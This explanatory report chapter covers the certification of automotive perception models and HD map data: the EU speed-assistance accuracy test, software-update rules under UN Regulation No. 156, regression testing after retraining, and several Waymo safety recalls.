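One European rule, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958, sets an accuracy threshold for perception and map data together. It covers intelligent speed assistance, which tells drivers the speed limit and warns them or gently intervenes when they exceed it. The system has been mandatory in every new car sold in the EU since July 2024, and the driver can override it.

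For approval, a car must complete a drive of at least 400 kilometres on urban roads, motorways and other roads outside towns. It must determine the correct speed limit for 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road. The test scores the car's final answer, whether it came from the camera, the map or a combination of them. Showing that the detector and the map are each good is therefore not enough if the software that combines them often picks the wrong one.

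The threshold is modest. On a 400-kilometre route, the car can show the wrong speed limit for 40 kilometres and still pass. If 100 kilometres of the route are urban, up to 20 kilometres of the errors can be in towns, where a wrong limit probably matters most. The illustrative national map described earlier had 14,600 wrong attributes, or 0.73% of the total. If those errors affected the same share of the distance, a car that displayed only the map's limits would score more than 99%.

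Measuring accuracy by distance can also hide errors on short stretches of road. Suppose the route passes 20 schools, each with a reduced limit for 300 metres. A car that misses all of these limits is wrong for only 6 kilometres. It scores 98.5% overall and, if all the schools are on the 100 urban kilometres, 94% in towns. Scoring a stop sign detector by frames has the same weakness, because the 5% of frames it misses may all show the same few signs.

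On motorways the sample may be too small to be reliable. If the limit changes every 10 kilometres, 160 kilometres of motorway contain only 16 limits. A car with a 70% chance of getting each limit right would have about a one in four chance of getting at least 13 right and passing the 80% threshold. The tester could reduce this chance by driving a longer route or counting each change of limit separately.

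The rule is still a useful precedent because it gives buyers a result that means roughly the same for every car and leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer. A version for automated driving would need a much stricter threshold, since no driver would be there to notice that a 100 km/h limit beside a school must be wrong. It should also count missed signs and short zones individually, and use roads that the supplier does not know in advance, because the map maker could otherwise correct the map along the test route.

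### What private certificates cover

A supplier often cannot wait for a vehicle's approval, because carmakers want evidence before they buy. Private assessors fill this gap. Four assessments mentioned earlier, all by the German company TÜV SÜD, show how differently they can be aimed:

| Company | What the assessor examined | Kind of assessment | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Version 5.2 of an operating system, against ISO 26262 at ASIL B | Product | Company blog |
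| Validas | Software development | Process | Certificate |
| Mobileye | Safety management system | Process | Company announcement |
| Einride | Safety governance, including upkeep of the safety case | Process | Trade press |

Only the Nvidia assessment concerns a product. It is useful because a perception model cannot work if the operating system stops it or corrupts its memory. Like the other three, though, it would not help a carmaker choose between two sign detectors.

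A certificate against ISO/PAS 8800 would be more useful to the buyer, because the assessor would examine the model's data, training and tests. The buyer would still need to see the thresholds the developer had chosen.

Certificates for HD maps need even more careful reading, because "the map" can refer to several things. One assessor might do a process assessment, examining how the company manages quality. Another might test the software that delivers map data to the car, which is a product and can have an ASIL. Neither assessment measures how many signs are missing from the data. A performance assessment would have to compare the map with reference data on roads chosen by the assessor, and the result would apply only to the regions tested and the date of the test.

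UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for autonomous products that lists the topics a safety case must address, including machine learning, and requires an independent assessment. It does not set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe a driving test. The assessment can expose serious gaps, such as a claim about snow based on tests in good weather, but outsiders can judge the assessment properly only if the developer publishes its scope and main findings along with the verdict.

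Some suppliers may eventually be able to get official approval. In October 2026 Britain and its approval authority presented initial ideas for approving an ADS separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. An authority could then audit the supplier once instead of for every car model. Britain also listed drawbacks: some requirements are hard to divide between two companies, the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility could become unclear. It suggested still validating the system in each vehicle, which would catch problems such as a camera mounted at a different height. The proposal concerns complete driving systems, so a company that sells only a sign detector or a map would still have to persuade each carmaker on its own.

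## Retraining, map updates and failures after approval

Type approval works well for a headlamp, which stays much the same for years. A perception model stops matching the approved type as soon as the developer retrains it, and a map changes whenever the map maker corrects an entry.

If a developer releases a new model every month and a new map every day, its fleet will run about 375 combinations of model and map in a year, even when every car always has the newest of both. If some cars miss updates, as many as 4,380 combinations are possible. Nobody can test them all from scratch, so the developer has to show that evidence for one combination still holds for the next.

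### One new image, several new results

Suppose a carmaker's fleet often misses stop signs half covered in snow. To collect examples, the cars could save images whenever the detector and the map disagree about a sign. This won't catch a miss if the map lacks the sign too. Staff then label the images and check them against the data requirements in the safety case. If all 500 new images come from one ski resort, the detector may learn to recognise the resort's wooden signposts instead of snowy signs.

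The developer adds the images to the training set and retrains the model. A toy detector shows what can go wrong. Its score is 0.6 times an object's redness plus 0.2 times how octagonal its outline is, and it reports a stop sign if the score exceeds 0.5. One training step on a snowy sign raises these two weights to 0.72 and 0.52:

| Object | Redness | Outline | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
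| Clean stop sign | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| Snowy stop sign | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.34 (missed) | 0.63 |
| Grey back of a stop sign | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.54 (false alarm) |

The detector now finds the snowy sign, but it also reports the back of a sign meant for traffic in the other direction. Real training also includes the old images, which correct many such side effects, but only in situations that the training set contains.

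Ordinary code is easier to retest than a retrained network. If a programmer changes one function, engineers can trace which parts of the program use it, then test only the function and those parts. Engineers can't leave out any part of a retrained network, because the same weights process every image. Even if the developer retrains only some layers, every image still passes through those layers.

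### Regression tests and impact analysis

A regression test checks whether things that worked before still work. Suppose the old model misses 30 of 30,000 recorded signs and the new one misses 24. The new model may have fixed 21 of the old misses and added 15 of its own. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 40% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of improvement. Engineers should examine each of the 15 newly missed signs, because the old model detected them. If most of those signs stand in front of red buildings, retraining has created a new weakness.

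The recordings also become less useful over time, because repeatedly choosing between models on the same 30,000 signs biases the result. Each release therefore needs some fresh signs. For a limit of one miss in 1,000, about 3,000 are enough, and a large fleet can pass that many in a day. No developer can repeat the test for every release if the limit is 10^-7 failures per hour, so the developer has to reuse older evidence and explain why it still applies.

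Change-impact analysis is meant to provide that explanation. Engineers list everything that depends on the updated component and decide which evidence they must renew. For the stop sign detector, the list includes the object database, the decision software and any monitor with a threshold based on the old model's confidence scores, because the new model may give high scores in different situations. If fleet cars use the detector to report signs to the map maker, the update can also affect the map.

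### What Regulation No. 156 requires

UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) sets rules for software updates in vehicles. It defines software as digital data and instructions, so the rules cover a network's weights. The European Union has made the regulation part of its type-approval requirements (EUR-Lex).

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, valid for up to three years. The system must include ways to determine:

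- which other systems depend on the one that the update changes
- whether the update affects a type-approved system
- whether it adds or alters functions
- whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle.

The manufacturer records the purpose of each update, the systems the update may affect and whether it asked an authority for approval. It must also confirm that the update passed verification and validation. An identification number, the RXSWIN, links software to the regulation under which an authority approved it. The manufacturer must change this number if an update leads to an extended or new approval. If a wireless update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

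*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the Vehicle Certification Agency (the British approval authority), describes the regulation as audit-based. Agency staff assess the manufacturer's management system and conduct interviews. The manufacturer therefore makes the first judgement about whether an update affects an approval.

After a manufacturer retrains a detector, earlier results from tests that depend on perception usually no longer cover the vehicle. But the regulation doesn't specify how many of those tests the manufacturer must repeat, and a manufacturer could wrongly treat the retrained detector as a routine improvement. Auditors should pick several past updates and compare the manufacturer's impact analysis for each one with how the cars behaved afterwards.

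Older cars may also have different cameras from new ones. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal to distinguish the software versions of registered vehicles from those of new vehicles when the hardware changes, and to avoid duplicate tests where possible. A perception model would often need the duplicate tests, because the same weights can perform differently with another camera.

### A retrained model as a new version

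According to a document on AI before the UN working party, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, regulated safety systems do not learn bit by bit while cars are in use. The document adds that retraining creates a new version, which needs new validation, verification and assessment before a controlled release under Regulation No. 156.

This is stricter than WP.29's earlier guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), which recommended that AI updates should not "significantly modify certified functions" unless certification resumes. A manufacturer could argue under that guidance that retraining on 500 snowy images changes nothing significant, but the newer position requires a new assessment even for a small retraining.

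However, the newer position is not yet binding. GlobalAutoRegs reported that in June 2026 the industry group AAPC commented that the UN's reference document on AI should support later regulation without pre-empting it.

The position seems right, provided that "assessment" does not require a developer to produce all the evidence again. The developer can reuse evidence about the camera hardware, the labelling procedure and the qualified tools if these have not changed, but needs new evidence about how often the model misses signs.

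Releasing the update to a few cars first can limit the harm from a fault that the tests missed. Suppose a fleet has 4,500 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, and a new fault appears on average once every 100,000 miles. If all the cars get the update at once, the fault will appear almost seven times a day. If only 45 cars get it, it will take about 44 days to reach a 95% chance that the fault has appeared at least once. Few developers would wait that long for every release, so staged release mainly catches faults that are fairly common.

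### How long a map entry stays valid

A map entry can become wrong without any update. If attributes of one kind change at a rate of λ per year, and the probability that an entry is out of date must stay below a small limit q, the car can trust the entry for about q/λ years after someone last confirmed it. The change rates below are illustrative:

| Attribute | Changes per year | Valid for, if q is 1 in 1,000 | Valid for, if q is 1 in 100,000 |
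|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.01 | 37 days | 9 hours |
| Lane marking | 0.05 | 7 days | 1.8 hours |
| Speed limit in roadworks | 12 | 44 minutes | 26 seconds |

A single expiry date for the whole map would therefore be too strict for some attributes or too lenient for others. The expiry period also has to start when someone last observed the sign, not when the car downloaded the file, so Abbaspour and colleagues' requirement for a map update every 24 hours would not be enough.

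The last row shows that some attributes change too fast for any survey. For these, the car has to rely on notices from the road authority or on its own sensors.

When map updates stop, the car's response should depend on whether its sensors can replace the expired entry. A camera can usually check lane markings, so the car can carry on and treat the map as a hint. At a junction where the map's stop sign entry has expired, the car can slow down in case there is a sign its sensors can't see. But sensors can't detect where a stretch of motorway approved for automated driving ends. If the map entry for that endpoint has expired, a Level 3 system should not activate, or should request a takeover if it is already driving.

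For such clearances, a safe design would have the carmaker renew permission regularly instead of sending a message only when it withdraws permission. A car that loses its connection could miss a withdrawal message without noticing, but with regular renewal its clearance would expire automatically. But a server failure could then disable the function in the whole fleet at once, so driverless cars would need a place to stop safely or enough time left on the clearance to finish the trip.

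A map updated daily might also be subject to Regulation No. 156, since the regulation's definition of software includes digital data. The regulation does not mention maps, so manufacturers and authorities have to decide how it applies. A full impact analysis for every moved sign would be impractical. It would make more sense to approve the update process, with limits on what a routine update may change, and to require a separate analysis for new attribute types or a new map-making model.

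### When the map and the road disagree

Suppose a car's map shows a stop sign but its camera detects none. The car should normally stop anyway, because an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than a missed sign. It can then send the carmaker the image, the position, and the map and model versions. The map maker might wait for three such reports before checking the entry, which would take less than an hour on a road with 100 fleet cars a day but three days on a road with only one.

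When the map and the detector disagree, someone has to determine which is wrong, because a map error calls for a map update and a detector error calls for retraining. Automating both corrections is risky. If the developer labels training images from the map and updates the map from the cars' detections, a sign missing from the map can stay missing, because the model is trained to ignore it and then doesn't detect it. Human checks or an independent survey can break this loop.

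In type approval, the vehicle manufacturer must answer to the authority for a wrong map entry that makes the vehicle unsafe, even if another company made the map. The Vehicle Certification Agency explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the related cybersecurity regulation, and that they must pass security requirements on to their suppliers. Carmakers could handle map data the same way, with contracts specifying how quickly the supplier must correct an error and how long it must keep its records. Without a record of each entry's source and last observation, investigators could not tell whether the map maker made a mistake or the road authority failed to announce a change.

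### Four failures in Waymo's fleet

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so its recall reports often concern software it has already replaced.

**The utility pole.** On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden pole in an alley while pulling over. The Robot Report gave its speed as 8 mph and noted that the poles were level with the road, not up on a kerb. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions:

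- The map had no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score, presumably an estimate of how serious a collision would be.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The crash probably would not have happened if either the score or the map had been correct. Waymo changed both, and by 6 June all 672 affected cars had the new software and a map that included the missing edges. Waymo also defined the recalled equipment by the dates of its software and map, and a certificate should identify what it covers in the same way.

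Waymo wrote that the map changes would ensure the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which suggests the old map did not. If the pole was in the map, a simple rule could have flagged it as an obstacle on the roadway without an edge. If it wasn't, a comparison with reference data could have shown that it was missing. A test class for poles without a kerb might have caught the wrong score.

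Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo attributed them to how its system detected the objects or responded to them. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions since December 2022. Waymo later reported nine more. Nobody was injured. Waymo had already been working on the problem, and it finished installing improved software across the fleet in December 2024.

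Chains across driveways are an obvious class of obstacle to test, because they are thin and the space behind them looks free. The developer could have hung different chains on a proving ground and varied the light and the vehicle's approach. About 300 varied trials without a collision would have supported the claim that the failure rate was below 1%. After the first collision, if not before, the developer should have added a test that every later release had to pass.

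American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of its cars stopped but drove on too early. Waymo had previously programmed them not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the system sometimes determined that a stopped car was blocking the bus and should move.

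The failure was in prediction and decision-making rather than detection, but it shows how changing one component can turn an older, harmless feature into a fault. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September. The company traced the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no related collisions.

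Impact analysis could have shown that the priority feature depended on the predictions. A regression test with stopped school buses could then have revealed the early starts. If the car started early in one of every 100 encounters, a test of 300 simulated encounters would have had a 95% chance of showing at least one early start. Simulation suits this test because the fault was in the car's decision rather than its perception of the bus.

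The correction may not have been enough. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining the remedy on 6 November 2026, and that most of the reported incidents happened after the update was complete. Vehicles were therefore still passing stopped buses, perhaps for a different reason, but the update may still have made this less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. At an unchanged rate, around 85% of the incidents would fall after the update, so even a clear majority could be consistent with a lower rate.

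In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported cases in San Francisco and Phoenix.

A second recall for closed lanes followed in November. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 entries into closed lanes. Days before the recall, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred the cars from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes the department as calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane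 problem and was still developing a remedy. It has temporarily removed freeways from the ODD, which is sensible but could have been done earlier.

On the same day, Waymo recalled the software because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Roadworks are common on freeways, so the operational design domain (ODD) and the test classes should have covered them before the first driverless trip. Notices from road authorities could have put many planned closures on the map. Emergency closures still require the car to recognise cones, signs and police vehicles by itself.

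### A safeguard, or testing on the public

There is a strong case for treating monitoring in service as part of certification, because tests before release cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates and roads keep changing afterwards. Wood and colleagues include field monitoring, change management and regression prevention in their chapter on verification and validation, so they don't regard the work as complete at release. The school bus case shows the benefit of monitoring, since Waymo noticed a warning sign before anyone was hurt.

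Critics can reply that other road users never agreed to take part in this process. Children leaving a school bus bear the risk of an unproven software release even if they never ride in a robotaxi. Given Waymo's low crash rate, keeping its cars off the road until every rare fault was known could cause more injuries than it prevented. But a low average crash rate does not justify releasing software with a fault that a simple test could have found.

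Monitoring also protects people only if a finding quickly leads to a correction:

| Failure | First event in the reports | Remedy in the whole fleet | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 16 days |
| Chains and gates | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | About 25 months |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025, now under review | 56 days |
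| Closed freeway lanes | By June 2026 | Not ready in late November 2026 | At least 5 months |

The most useful distinction is between situations the developer could reasonably have foreseen and those it could not. Monitoring may be the only practical way to find some faults that involve unusual combinations, such as the pole in the alley. Chains, school buses and roadworks are familiar enough to test before release. The failures that monitoring finds in these situations are mostly ones that such tests could have caught without putting the public at risk.

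In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding to the new UN rules a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet and an explicit link from monitoring results to a review of the approval, GlobalAutoRegs reported. This link would be more effective if developers specified beforehand, in the safety case, which findings would require them to suspend a function. For example, a developer could commit in advance to taking its cars off freeways after the second entry into a closed lane, rather than waiting until after the eleventh to decide whether to do so.
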